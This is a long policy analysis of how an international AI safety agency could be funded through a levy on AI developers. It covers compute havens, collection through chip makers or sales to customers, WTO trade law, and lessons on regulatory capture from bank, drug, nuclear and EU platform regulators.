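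A cost-apportioned levy could avoid that loss, and the European bank levy already adjusts contributions for risk in a similar way. Suppose two developers use equal amounts of compute and split the cost of the agency's $100 million budget. If they have the same risk weighting, each pays $50 million. If one has a weighting of 0.8 and the other 1.5, they pay about $35 million and $65 million. If the riskier developer then improves to 0.8, both pay $50 million. Each developer gains by becoming safer than its rival, and the agency always receives its full budget. The weightings would only need to rank developers sensibly, which is easier than calculating the dollar value of a catastrophe.

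Lower charges could still have side effects. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a developer that is only slightly more concerned about safety than its rivals often makes the race more dangerous. This result may not apply to a lower levy, because their subsidy is unconditional and a developer would have to pass tests to qualify for the lower rate. The finding is still a reason to test real safeguards instead of rewarding companies for sounding cautious.

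A levy could apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as a common threshold for extra scrutiny, and expects regulators to raise it over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. Covering so few systems would keep collection simple, but the levy would miss smaller models, which can become dangerous as training methods improve. Developers might also restructure their work to stay just below the threshold, which is why Faivre and Cen call such thresholds brittle. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* advises governments not to use compute thresholds to decide how much risk is acceptable.

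A refundable deposit would encourage safety after release. Before releasing a model, a developer might deposit $500 million for three years, and the agency would then return the money, minus the cost of any proven harm. If the deposit earned 4% and the developer could have earned 10% elsewhere, the developer would lose about $30 million a year. Deposits might work well for harms like the cyber attack on Hugging Face, where investigators can identify the victim and estimate the damage. They would not cover a catastrophe, or harm that appeared after the refund. The agency could not count on deposits to pay its staff. A court or another independent body should decide on deductions so that the agency could not profit from finding fault.

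### Would payment become permission to proceed?

Some critics worry that companies would see a levy as the price of doing something dangerous and feel free to carry on. Faivre and Cen take this objection seriously, especially for irreversible harms such as those from unsafe AI development.

The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini counted how many parents collected their children late from ten day-care centres in Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a few dollars at the time, for arriving more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents at those centres roughly doubled and stayed high even after the centres dropped the fine.

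One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. They may also have inferred from the fine that nothing worse would happen if they were late. A much larger fine might have worked, so the study does not show that charges always backfire.

AI companies already weigh costs against profits, so a levy would probably weaken their sense of obligation less than the fine weakened the parents'. But many of their safety commitments are voluntary, and a company might find these easier to abandon if it could say it was already paying for safety. A very low levy could give companies this excuse without being large enough to discourage anything.

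Governments can reduce the danger by keeping the levy separate from permission to train or release a model. Paying vehicle tax does not entitle a driver to drive drunk, and oil companies' payments to the compensation funds do not excuse a shipowner from liability for a spill. In Belfield's plan, only developers that submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier systems. A levy could fund that oversight, and the agency could still refuse permission to a developer that had paid in full.

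A levy law should state that payment is no defence in court and does not reduce what a company owes its victims, because companies may ask for something in return for paying. Mensch's proposed European levy, for example, would protect AI developers from liability for training on freely accessible material. A similar bargain over safety would give developers the licence that critics fear.

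## Could a levy work if major AI states stayed out?

A coalition without the United States and China could still charge AI companies, but it would have to base the levy on something other than the data centres on its own territory. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026).

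These figures describe where the machines are, not who owns them. The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026) reported that the United States "controls" three-quarters of the computing power, but an American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi counts towards the 10%. American companies would therefore owe part of a levy even if their government stayed out. The table applies the panel's shares to the 10 million chips in the earlier comparison:

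| Who takes part | Share of compute | A charge of $50 per chip raises | Charge per chip needed to raise $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country | 100% | $500 million | $50 |
| All except China | 85% | $425 million | $59 |
| All except the United States | 25% | $125 million | $200 |
| All except both | 10% | $50 million | $500 |

A charge of $500 a year is about 6 cents an hour, or 3% of a rental price of $2 an hour. That might be enough to make a company build its next data centre elsewhere, so the absence of the two largest hosts would worsen the second problem, relocation to smaller hosts.

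### Would companies move to avoid a small levy?

A *compute haven* is a country that attracts data centres by staying outside a levy. At the electricity rate used earlier, a company would save about $25 million a year by moving a one-gigawatt data centre to a haven. Such a data centre costs at least $50 billion with its chips, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Other differences between sites could easily matter more. Apart from the construction cost, these are illustrative figures:

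| Difference between two sites | Value to the company |
|---|---|
| No levy | $25 million a year |
| Insurance cheaper by 0.1% of the site's value | $50 million a year |
| Electricity cheaper by 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $88 million a year |
| Opening a month earlier, if capital costs 10% a year | $417 million, once |
| Exemption from a 6% sales tax on $30 billion of equipment | $1.8 billion, once |

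Many American states already offer data centres sales tax exemptions. Opening a data centre two days earlier would make up for a year's levy, and a subsidy of 1% of the construction cost would cover the levy for 20 years. But a tax a hundred times as large, closer to what Bridgewater proposed, would cost the same data centre $2.5 billion a year and give companies a strong reason to avoid it.

The Gulf states show what attracts data centres. Aaron Bartnick, a former White House technology official, told The Wall Street Journal that they offered "abundant capital, cheap energy and easy construction". The United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi in 2025, and Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than six gigawatts. Small countries can host only a limited number of such projects. The Abu Dhabi campus alone could use power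 equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain. Construction on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has continued despite a sharp rise in insurance costs, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). If air attacks have not stopped these projects, an annual levy of 0.05% of their cost would hardly do so. But state-backed companies may have political reasons to continue, and foreign tenants seem more cautious. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, which had agreed to be the Abu Dhabi campus's first tenant, had not signed a lease by September.

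A haven also needs chips, and the United States controls exports of the best ones. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for access to Nvidia's chips, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The Trump administration has since let G42, the Emirati company leading the campus, and certain other firms buy advanced chips without seeking permission each time (Prensa Libre's *Medio Oriente mantiene su apuesta por los centros de datos*). If the United States joined a levy, it could refuse chips to countries that undercut the levy, but if it stayed out it would have no reason to do so and would itself be the largest haven.

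Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 to save land and power, and developers built many in the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor instead. Paying a little more would not have let them build in Singapore, so Johor's growth is weak evidence of how they would respond to a small levy.

### Training and services

Developers can train a model almost anywhere with enough chips and power, because customers don't use it until it is finished. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about a terabyte at one byte each. A developer could send it to another continent in less than 15 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection. A levy on training would therefore be easier to avoid than a levy on services, at least for training runs that had not yet started.

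Services for customers are less mobile, but some can still run in distant data centres. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip between London and Dubai, which are about 5,500 kilometres apart, takes at least 55 milliseconds. Somebody waiting several seconds for a chatbot to write a paragraph would not notice that delay, but a phone assistant or a system that checks card payments for fraud might need a closer data centre.

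Laws can also keep services in place. The UAE generally restricts where its companies store data, although it let some move data abroad after the attacks. Computing work can sometimes move even though the buildings can't. Amazon told its customers in the region to move to data centres elsewhere, and many did so while its buildings there were damaged.

### Collecting from the makers of chips

A coalition could avoid the problem of location by collecting the levy before chips reach a data centre. The UN panel names three companies that each have at least 80% of the world market for one step in AI chip production. ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the leading chips, and Nvidia of the United States designs them.

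Without American help, the best place to collect would be TSMC's factories. The levy could work in four steps:

1. Taiwan's government would charge TSMC $50 for every finished AI chip above a set performance.
2. TSMC would add the charge to its bills to Nvidia, Google and other designers.
3. Those companies would absorb the cost or pass it on to buyers, including data centres in Texas.
4. Taiwan would send the money to the oversight agency.

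If TSMC made 10 million such chips a year, the levy would raise $500 million, mostly from chips bound for countries outside the coalition.

The Netherlands could instead charge ASML. If ASML sold $40 billion of equipment a year, a rate of 1.25% would raise the same $500 million. But ASML's machines also make chips for phones and laptops, so people who buy those devices would help pay for AI inspections. The levy would not cover machines that factories already owned. Neither levy would cover chips that China makes with its own equipment, and a high rate would give buyers another reason to prefer those chips.

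The main obstacle is that Taiwan and the Netherlands would risk a dispute with the United States. Taiwan depends on American weapons and would be unlikely to endanger that relationship over $500 million for an international agency. Both governments have also sided with Washington on supply chains. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Netherlands and the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chips and minerals, in June 2026, and that Taiwan endorsed its principles separately.

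Pax Silica could eventually make an upstream levy easier to administer. The State Department is offering money for a platform that would record where chips come from and speed their shipment, starting with Panama's ports and customs authorities. A tax authority could use these records to check manufacturers' sales, but only if the United States agreed.

### Charging where the customer is

A coalition could also base the levy on where buyers are, as many countries do with value added tax (VAT). A developer would use billing addresses and bank details to identify customers in member states, then apply the levy to what those customers paid, wherever its models ran. It would file a return in one member state, which would pass the money to the agency. The European Union already makes foreign companies collect VAT on digital services they sell to European consumers.

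A company would not reduce its token tax bill by moving a data centre or its headquarters. Irwin and colleagues see this as an advantage over a higher corporate tax, which would give companies a reason to run their models in low-tax countries. They also cite evidence that innovative companies tend to move to places with lower tax rates.

Customers could still try to hide their location. A bank in Frankfurt might buy tokens through its New York office, so the law would have to divide the bill according to where employees used the service. If the bank spent $10 million and 60% of the use was in Germany, it would owe $22,200 at a rate of 0.37%. Avoiding the levy would probably cost more than that in legal fees.

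If a developer with no office in the coalition refused to collect the levy, its business customers there could pay it themselves, as they already do with VAT on many imported services. Members could ban developers that refused to register from selling to consumers. Like any charge on sales, the levy would still not cover models that a developer used only internally. Those could include some of the most powerful models, since the UN panel expects that national security concerns will probably restrict access to them.

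### A border adjustment for one provider

A border adjustment would be useful if the coalition preferred to charge its own data centres for compute, because their customers could otherwise switch to foreign providers outside the levy. The adjustment would charge those providers for the compute used to provide services they sold in the coalition, minus any similar levy they had paid at home.

Suppose the coalition charges 0.57 cents per chip-hour. A foreign provider sells $200 million of AI services a year to customers in the coalition. It uses 300 million chip-hours to run models worldwide and 100 million to train them. Customers in the coalition use a quarter of its tokens. The provider's home government charges 0.2 cents per chip-hour.

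| Item | Evidence | With full records | With sales records only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in the coalition | Invoices | $200 million | $200 million |
| Worldwide chip-hours | Usage logs and chip register | 400 million | Unknown |
| Coalition's share of use | Tokens by customer location | 25% | Unknown |
| Chip-hours to charge | Calculation or default | 100 million | 160 million |
| Charge at 0.57 cents | | $570,000 | $912,000 |
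| Levy paid at home | Official receipt | −$200,000 | No deduction |
| Amount due | | $370,000 | $912,000 |

The default is 0.8 chip-hours per dollar of sales, but this provider used 0.5, so it would save $542,000 by supplying its records. If the coalition set the default at 0.5, an inefficient provider that used 0.7 would save money by withholding its records. The default therefore has to be higher than the average, but a very high one would look like a penalty on foreigners. Irwin and colleagues suggest that an independent commission should set the standard amounts in their token tax and update them regularly, which would help here too.

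The calculation would also need rules for spreading the cost of training over the years a model earned money. Inspectors would have to check usage logs in countries that had not agreed to let them in. This work would bring in $370,000, or about 0.19% of the provider's coalition sales. A levy on sales would need only invoices and would treat domestic and foreign providers alike without any adjustment.

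### Europe's carbon border charge

The European Union has begun to do something similar with carbon. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism at first only required importers to report emissions, but began charging for them in January 2026. It covers imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must declare the emissions from making the goods and buy certificates at a price based on the EU's carbon market. They can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad.

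An importer that lacks verified figures from the producer can use the EU's default values for emissions. These include a mark-up, which for most goods is 10% for 2026 and will rise to 30% by 2028. The mark-up makes missing data expensive for the importer, as the 0.8 chip-hours figure does in the example. Importers that bring in less than 50 tonnes of most covered goods a year owe nothing.

The first year of the EU's carbon border charge provides little evidence about whether importers will pay. Under rules the EU adopted in 2025, importers cannot buy certificates for their 2026 imports until February 2027, and their first annual declarations are due that September. The charge also applies to only a small fraction of emissions at first, and that fraction increases until 2034. Any revenue will go to European public budgets, not an international climate fund.

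Carbon is easier to charge at a border than AI. Customs officials can weigh a shipment of steel and hold it until the importer shows its authorisation. A steelworks that keeps the same product and process also emits about the same amount each year. An AI service arrives over the internet rather than through customs, and the computation behind each answer can change whenever the developer updates its model.

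### Would trade law allow it?

In 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads and streamed films. They renewed this moratorium repeatedly until their March 2026 ministerial conference in Cameroon. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) reports that the United States wanted to extend it to the end of 2030, while Brazil and Turkey wanted a two-year extension. The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) says that Brazil and Turkey blocked an agreement among 164 members. The moratorium expired, and a WTO meeting on 5 and 6 October ended without a decision to revive it (McLoone, 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

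The moratorium's expiry removes a fairly weak objection to an AI levy. The moratorium was a political promise that members could not enforce through the WTO's dispute system, and it applied only to customs duties. A levy that foreign and domestic companies both pay is an internal tax, and Jose notes that some charges on digital imports might in practice count as internal taxes too. A border adjustment looks more like a duty because only foreign providers would owe it.

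An internal tax can still break trade rules if it treats foreign companies worse than local ones. A revenue threshold that in practice covered every American developer and exempted every European one would be open to challenge. WTO rules on goods expressly allow a border adjustment, which is a charge on imports equal to an internal tax on the same domestic product, but the agreement on services has no matching provision. WTO members have never settled whether electronic transmissions are goods or services, so a coalition could not be sure which rules applied to a border adjustment.

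Newer agreements may be more restrictive than the old moratorium. Sixty-seven WTO members plan to apply an Agreement on Electronic Commerce that permanently bans duties on transmissions between them and on the content transmitted. Other members have blocked its recognition as a WTO agreement, and the United States disputes the WTO chief's right to act as its official keeper, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). A group of 23 members has also promised since May not to charge one another such duties. Because of these and other commitments, the law firm Hogan Lovells expected the moratorium's expiry to have little immediate effect.

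The United States has gone further in deals with individual countries. Jose cites an analysis of nine recent tariff deals, which found that the United States had threatened higher tariffs to seek commitments on issues including digital services taxes and equal treatment for American digital products. Indonesia, the only WTO member known to have created tariff categories for digital goods, agreed to abolish them. Even if WTO rules allowed a country with such a deal to join an AI levy, its commitments to the United States might not.

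These disputes might never get a final WTO ruling. The WTO's appeals body has not worked since 2019 because members could not agree on new judges, so a government that loses a case can block the result by appealing. Governments have done this 25 times, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). This would protect a coalition from a ruling against it, but would also make it harder for the coalition to use the WTO against retaliatory tariffs.

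### What could a coalition of willing states raise?

Irwin and colleagues argue that a regional coalition would be harder to stop than a single country. They point out that the European Union passed its data protection law and AI Act despite American opposition. The 21 countries whose leaders called for mandatory testing in September 2026 would be obvious candidates to join a coalition.

No reliable figures show how much AI revenue comes from these countries. As a rough guide, the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia together produce about 30% of world economic output, though AI spending may be more concentrated in the United States. The table uses the $135 billion in combined annual revenue reported for OpenAI and Anthropic:

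| Coalition's share of AI sales | Sales to charge | Raised at 0.37% | Rate that raises $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $13.5 billion | $50 million | 0.74% |
| 20% | $27 billion | $100 million | 0.37% |
| 30% | $40.5 billion | $150 million | 0.25% |

A fairly small coalition could therefore match the combined budgets of the British and American testing institutes with a levy of less than 1%. Developers would be unlikely to give up billions of dollars of sales to avoid it. Charging other developers, such as Google, would raise more money or allow a lower rate. The coalition would not need to inspect foreign data centres to collect the levy, and countries could join later without renegotiating the whole scheme.

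American retaliation could still cost far more than the levy raised. A 1% tariff on $500 billion of exports would come to $5 billion a year, which is 50 times a levy of $100 million. Canada gave up its digital services tax under this kind of pressure. The United States could also restrict members' access to chips or to the strongest models, which they could not easily replace.

Potential members also have ties to AI groups led by the United States or China. The European Union, Germany and the Netherlands are among the 24 signatories of Pax Silica, and 35 nations including the United States signed a statement in favour of rapid AI growth at its June summit. China plans a World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries have agreed to establish. Neither group is known to forbid an AI levy, but members may not want to annoy the country that leads theirs. Even the European Union, which Irwin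 and colleagues cite as an example of firmness, has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months.

A coalition could probably make a levy work if the United States merely stayed out, but probably not if it fought back. The best design would be a low levy on sales to customers in member states, applied equally to companies from every country. If Washington threatened tariffs anyway, 25 governments would have little reason to defend the levy, because they could raise the same $100 million by contributing an average of $4 million each. Neither the levy nor the contributions would give the agency a right to enter the American and Chinese data centres that hold 90% of the leading clusters' computing power.

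## What happens when a regulator's budget grows with the industry it oversees?

A regulator funded by a share of an industry's revenue receives more money when the industry grows, risks losing money when it offends a large company, and may have to cut staff in a slump. Research on American banks suggests that fees can make supervisors more lenient. It is much less clear whether fees have made medicines less safe. An AI agency would be more exposed to these pressures than most regulators because two or three companies could supply most of its money. All the evidence comes from American regulators and the European Union, not from an international inspectorate.

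### Three ways that money can influence a regulator

Suppose an AI agency raises $100 million a year through a levy of about 0.074% on the $135 billion in combined revenue reported for OpenAI and Anthropic. Its budget grows with AI revenue, so its managers have a reason to welcome fast growth. If the agency blocks a model that would have earned $5 billion in revenue, it loses $3.7 million, enough to pay about 15 inspectors $250,000 each. If AI revenue falls, the agency has to cut its spending, perhaps just when struggling developers are cutting their safety teams.

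A cost-apportioned levy removes most of these direct effects because the governing body approves the budget before the cost is divided among the payers. The payers can still pressure the governing body.

| Source of influence | Fixed-rate levy | Cost-apportioned levy |
|---|---|---|
| Industry growth | Agency gets more money automatically | Agency gets more only if the governing body agrees |
| Loss of a large payer | Agency loses that payer's share | Other payers owe more and may demand a smaller budget |
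| Slump | Agency's income falls | Income holds, but the rate rises when companies can least afford it |

### How Countrywide changed its regulator

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised American savings banks, known as thrifts, and depended on the fees they paid. A bank could switch regulators by changing its charter, the licence under which it operated, and the new regulator then collected its fees. In March 2007 Countrywide, then the largest mortgage lender in the United States, moved its bank from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the OTS.

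Washington Mutual paid even more, supplying between 12% and 15% of the OTS's revenue from 2003 to 2008, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a US Senate subcommittee. OTS examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years, but the agency did not make it correct them. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history. Congress voted in 2010 to abolish the OTS.

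Thrifts specialised in mortgages, so a housing crash would have hurt them under any regulator, however it was funded. Like the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the Comptroller of the Currency depended on fees from banks. The OTS was unusual in how much it stood to lose if one or two lenders left, and the lenders knew they could leave.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) studied American banks that state and federal supervisors take turns examining on a schedule fixed by law, so a bank can't pick an easier examiner in a bad year. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did, according to the abstract of Seru's *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation*. According to an earlier abstract of *Inconsistent Regulators*, banks reported more bad loans and lower profits under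 federal supervisors, and banks failed more often in states with more lenient supervision.

Most state supervisors charge the banks they examine, while the federal supervisors in this rotation did not. Fees might therefore explain some of the gap, but the two groups also differ in other ways. The version published in 2014 links state supervisors' leniency to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, a shortage of resources. It found no support for the theory that examiners hoped for jobs at the banks.

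*Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) links higher fees to more lenient bank supervision and greater risk-taking. It uses points in federal fee schedules where the charge on each extra dollar of a bank's assets changes. This is the closest evidence on the question an AI levy raises, although a bank supervisor has many more payers than an AI agency would have.

### Drug companies, fees and deadlines

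The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviewing new medicines since 1992. In return, it accepted deadlines, now usually ten months for a standard application and six for a priority one. Fees pay for about two-thirds of its work on human medicines. The fee for a full application is more than $4 million and is owed when the company applies, so the FDA does not earn more by approving the drug.

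*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds that a manufacturer later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline, and the odds of a later warning of the most serious kind were 4.4 times as high. Very few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the estimate for withdrawals is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed the classification of some drugs and found no significant difference in the agency's own data.

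Other researchers have found little or no harm overall. Berndt and colleagues reported in 2005 that the FDA's faster reviews had not led to a significantly higher rate of safety withdrawals. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to medicines had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that the loss would be about 56,000 years of life even if the fees were to blame for all the harm from drugs submitted under the fee system and later withdrawn for safety reasons.

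These findings are compatible, because rushing a few decisions could cause harm even if faster reviews helped patients on balance. Faster reviews may not bring the same benefits in AI. A patient can die waiting for a medicine, but delaying a chatbot by a month seldom does as much harm, and misjudging a dangerous model could hurt people who never used it.

The fees may also matter less than what companies get for them. Congress renews the FDA's fee programme every five years, after the agency negotiates its performance goals, including review deadlines, with the drug industry. AI developers would probably ask for deadlines too. An agency could accept a target for its average review time, but it should be able to extend any review without losing money, and a missed deadline should never allow a model to be released.

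### The nuclear regulator's bill

The US nuclear industry pays for most of its regulator's budget but doesn't set the amount. Congress decides each year how much the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may spend, recently more than $900 million. The Commission must then recover nearly all of that from the companies it regulates, apart from the cost of some activities that Congress excludes. Before fiscal 2021, it had to recover about 90%.

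Companies pay the Commission an hourly rate for its work on their applications and inspections. The Commission divides most of the remaining cost among them as annual fees of more than $5 million for each operating reactor. Every year it publishes its calculations and invites comments before finalizing the fees. The money goes to the Treasury.

This arrangement does not automatically reward the Commission for approving more reactors, but closures raise the fees for the reactors that remain. If 94 reactors each pay $5 million and ten shut, the other 84 must pay about $5.6 million each to raise the same $470 million. Since 2019, a law has capped the annual fee per reactor, allowing for inflation. The cap protects the remaining companies from steep increases, but it also puts pressure on the Commission to spend less as the industry shrinks, even if ageing reactors need more inspections.

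Capping hourly fees can also put pressure on inspectors to hurry. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Commission to set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors, and to enforce its deadlines by capping the hourly fees it could recover. A difficult application could therefore cost the Commission more than it was allowed to charge. An AI agency would face the same problem if it charged a fixed price per evaluation and then needed twice as long to investigate a worrying result.

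### Europe's fee on the largest platforms

The European Union already makes technology companies pay for their own supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It estimates next year's supervision costs and divides them among the services according to their average number of monthly users. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income.

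The limit reflects a company's ability to pay. European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) explains that the fee should not threaten a company's viability and that a company making a loss should pay nothing. European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out what happens to the unpaid part of the bill, which passes to companies still below their limits, in proportion to their users, until nothing is left. In this hypothetical example, three companies have to cover €50 million:

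| Company | Users | Share based on users | Worldwide profit | Limit | Final fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | €25 million | €100 billion | €50 million | €45 million |
| B | 60 million | €15 million | €10 billion | €5 million | €5 million |
| C | 40 million | €10 million | None | €0 | €0 |

Company A has half the users but pays 90% of the bill. A rule meant to be fair to weaker companies has made the regulator depend on Company A for most of its funding.

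In the first year of the EU's Digital Services Act supervisory fee, the Commission needed €45.2 million. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that X and Amazon appeared likely to pay nothing because of their 2022 results. Google's share was €22 million, almost half of the total, according to Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA*. SiliconANGLE (2024) put Meta's bill at about €11 million and TikTok's at about €3.9 million, so the three companies supplied roughly four-fifths of the money. Meta and TikTok went to court, complaining that companies with losses paid nothing.

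The companies won in September 2025, but on different grounds. The Commission had counted users with a common method based on data from two outside firms, and attached the method to each company's bill. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union accepted that the Commission could use a common method and outside data. But it ruled that the method was an essential part of the fee and so belonged in a delegated act, a type of EU rule that the European Parliament and national governments can block. The court annulled the bills without ruling on the complaint about loss-making companies.

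The court let the Commission keep the money temporarily because immediate refunds could have left it unable to do its job. Meta's and TikTok's fees together made up about a third of the first year's total. According to the General Court of the European Union's press release, *Digital Services Act* (2025), the Commission must correct the problem within 12 months of the judgments becoming final. By March 2026 both judgments were under appeal, so that period had not begun. Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* that the Commission had made the new method a lower priority.

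All the companies paid their 2025 bills on time, for a total of €54.8 million, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). But the same report lists 11 pending court cases over the fees, six of them about the 2025 bills. Amazon, which had seemed likely to escape the first fee, brought one of these.

The fees do not seem to have stopped the Commission from acting against the companies that pay them. It had opened 19 formal proceedings by the end of 2025 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, on X that December. X had appeared likely to pay no fee in 2023, but one fine is not enough to show whether the Commission treats large payers more gently. Nobody knows how many cases it would have opened if it were funded differently.

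The fee will soon apply to an AI company. In August 2026 the European Commission put OpenAI's ChatGPT under the Act's rules for very large search engines, according to its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* says OpenAI had reported 159 million monthly ChatGPT users in the EU. The extra obligations begin by January 2027, so ChatGPT should enter the fee calculation for that year. If OpenAI is still making a loss, it will owe nothing, and other companies will pay for its supervision. An AI agency that copied the profit limit might have to get most of its budget from Google, because OpenAI and Anthropic have reported no profits.

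### What would protect an AI agency?

If a levy on revenue covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, each would supply about half the agency's budget. Including Google and other developers would reduce those shares, but the largest payer could still supply a much bigger share than Washington Mutual did at the Office of Thrift Supervision. A developer also controls access to its unreleased models and can hire the agency's best staff, so protecting the budget would remove only some of the developer's influence over the agency.

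The most useful protection is to have member states set the budget, because the agency would then not gain from industry growth or lose money by blocking a model. Member states should approve the budget for several years at a time, so that a government angry about one decision could not cut the agency's funding a few months later. Developers could comment on the costs but should have no vote. The rule for measuring each payer's share should also be in the founding agreement, so that a developer can't challenge its bill on the grounds that Meta and TikTok used successfully. A government that hosts the largest developers might still represent their interests in the governing body.

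Suppose one developer supplies 40% of a $100 million annual budget and withholds its payments during a two-year court case. The agency would need $80 million in reserve to keep working normally. If it collected an extra $10 million a year, building that reserve would take eight years, so member states should provide a loan or guarantee at the start. A court order to keep paying during a dispute would reduce the amount needed.

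**A limit on any payer's share.** The oil funds' Supplementary Fund once had such a limit for countries. Suppose five developers have 45%, 35%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the levy base, and none may pay more than 25% of the budget. If smaller developers cover the shortfall, the division changes as follows:

| Developer's share of the base | Bill without a limit | Bill with a 25% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | $45 million | $25 million |
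| 35% | $35 million | $25 million |
| 10% | $10 million | $25 million |
| 5% | $5 million | $12.5 million |
| 5% | $5 million | $12.5 million |

If the three smaller developers covered the $30 million that the two largest no longer paid, they would pay two and a half times as much as before. Having member states cover it would be fairer. The agency would then depend less on any one company, but it would need some ordinary dues. With only three payers, a 25% limit on each would raise at most $75 million of the $100 million budget.

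A fixed-rate levy could have a ceiling, so that the agency kept no more than its approved budget and returned any surplus. This would remove most of the agency's financial interest in a boom but would not protect its budget in a slump. The European fee already has a rule for surpluses. The European Commission expected to spend €58.2 million on supervision in 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned. It will deduct the difference of nearly €15.7 million from its estimate for 2027. An AI agency should use any surplus first to fill its reserve and then to reduce future bills. If it had to return every unspent dollar immediately, managers would have a reason to spend the money before the year ended, even if they didn't need to.

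**Collection by a separate body.** National tax authorities or a small treaty secretariat could calculate the bills, collect the money and defend the levy in court, so inspectors would never have to negotiate a payment with a developer they were investigating. The European Commission, by contrast, has to defend its fees against some of the companies it supervises. Separate collection would work best with a budget that no single payer could change, because everyone in such a small industry would still know who was paying.

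Revenue from charges meant to discourage dangerous work should not fund the agency, because these charges raise less money when they succeed. Revenue from any fines should not fund it either.

### Would money from governments be safer?

A regulator funded each year by a legislature depends on politicians instead. Companies can lobby those politicians, who can also punish the regulator by cutting its budget, without changing the law. State-chartered American banks pay more to borrow and raise capital in states where a political appointee chairs the banking regulator. The gap widens before an election for governor, perhaps because investors trust the regulator's judgements less.

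The former regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies, had both problems. The companies supplied its money, but Congress had to approve its spending every year. In 2004, while the regulator was investigating Fannie Mae's accounts, Senate appropriators proposed withholding $10 million until it had a new director. In 2008, Congress replaced the regulator with one that could charge the companies without yearly approval. An AI agency funded by a few developers could face similar pressure, so a budget set by governments protects it only if those governments can't easily reopen the decision.

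Public money doesn't guarantee good supervision either. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, whose budget Congress approves each year, missed Bernard Madoff's investment fraud despite repeated warnings. Appropriations also may not keep up with an industry's growth. The American AI testing centre received $10 million a year for three years while AI companies grew rapidly. A fixed-rate levy would at least have given it more money as its work increased.

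An apportioned levy with a five-year budget would reduce both kinds of dependence, as long as the budget could rise when there were more models to test. Member states could use reports from outside experts to agree on a cost per evaluation and a yearly estimate of how many are needed. The agency would then get more money when it had more work, even in a year when AI revenue fell.
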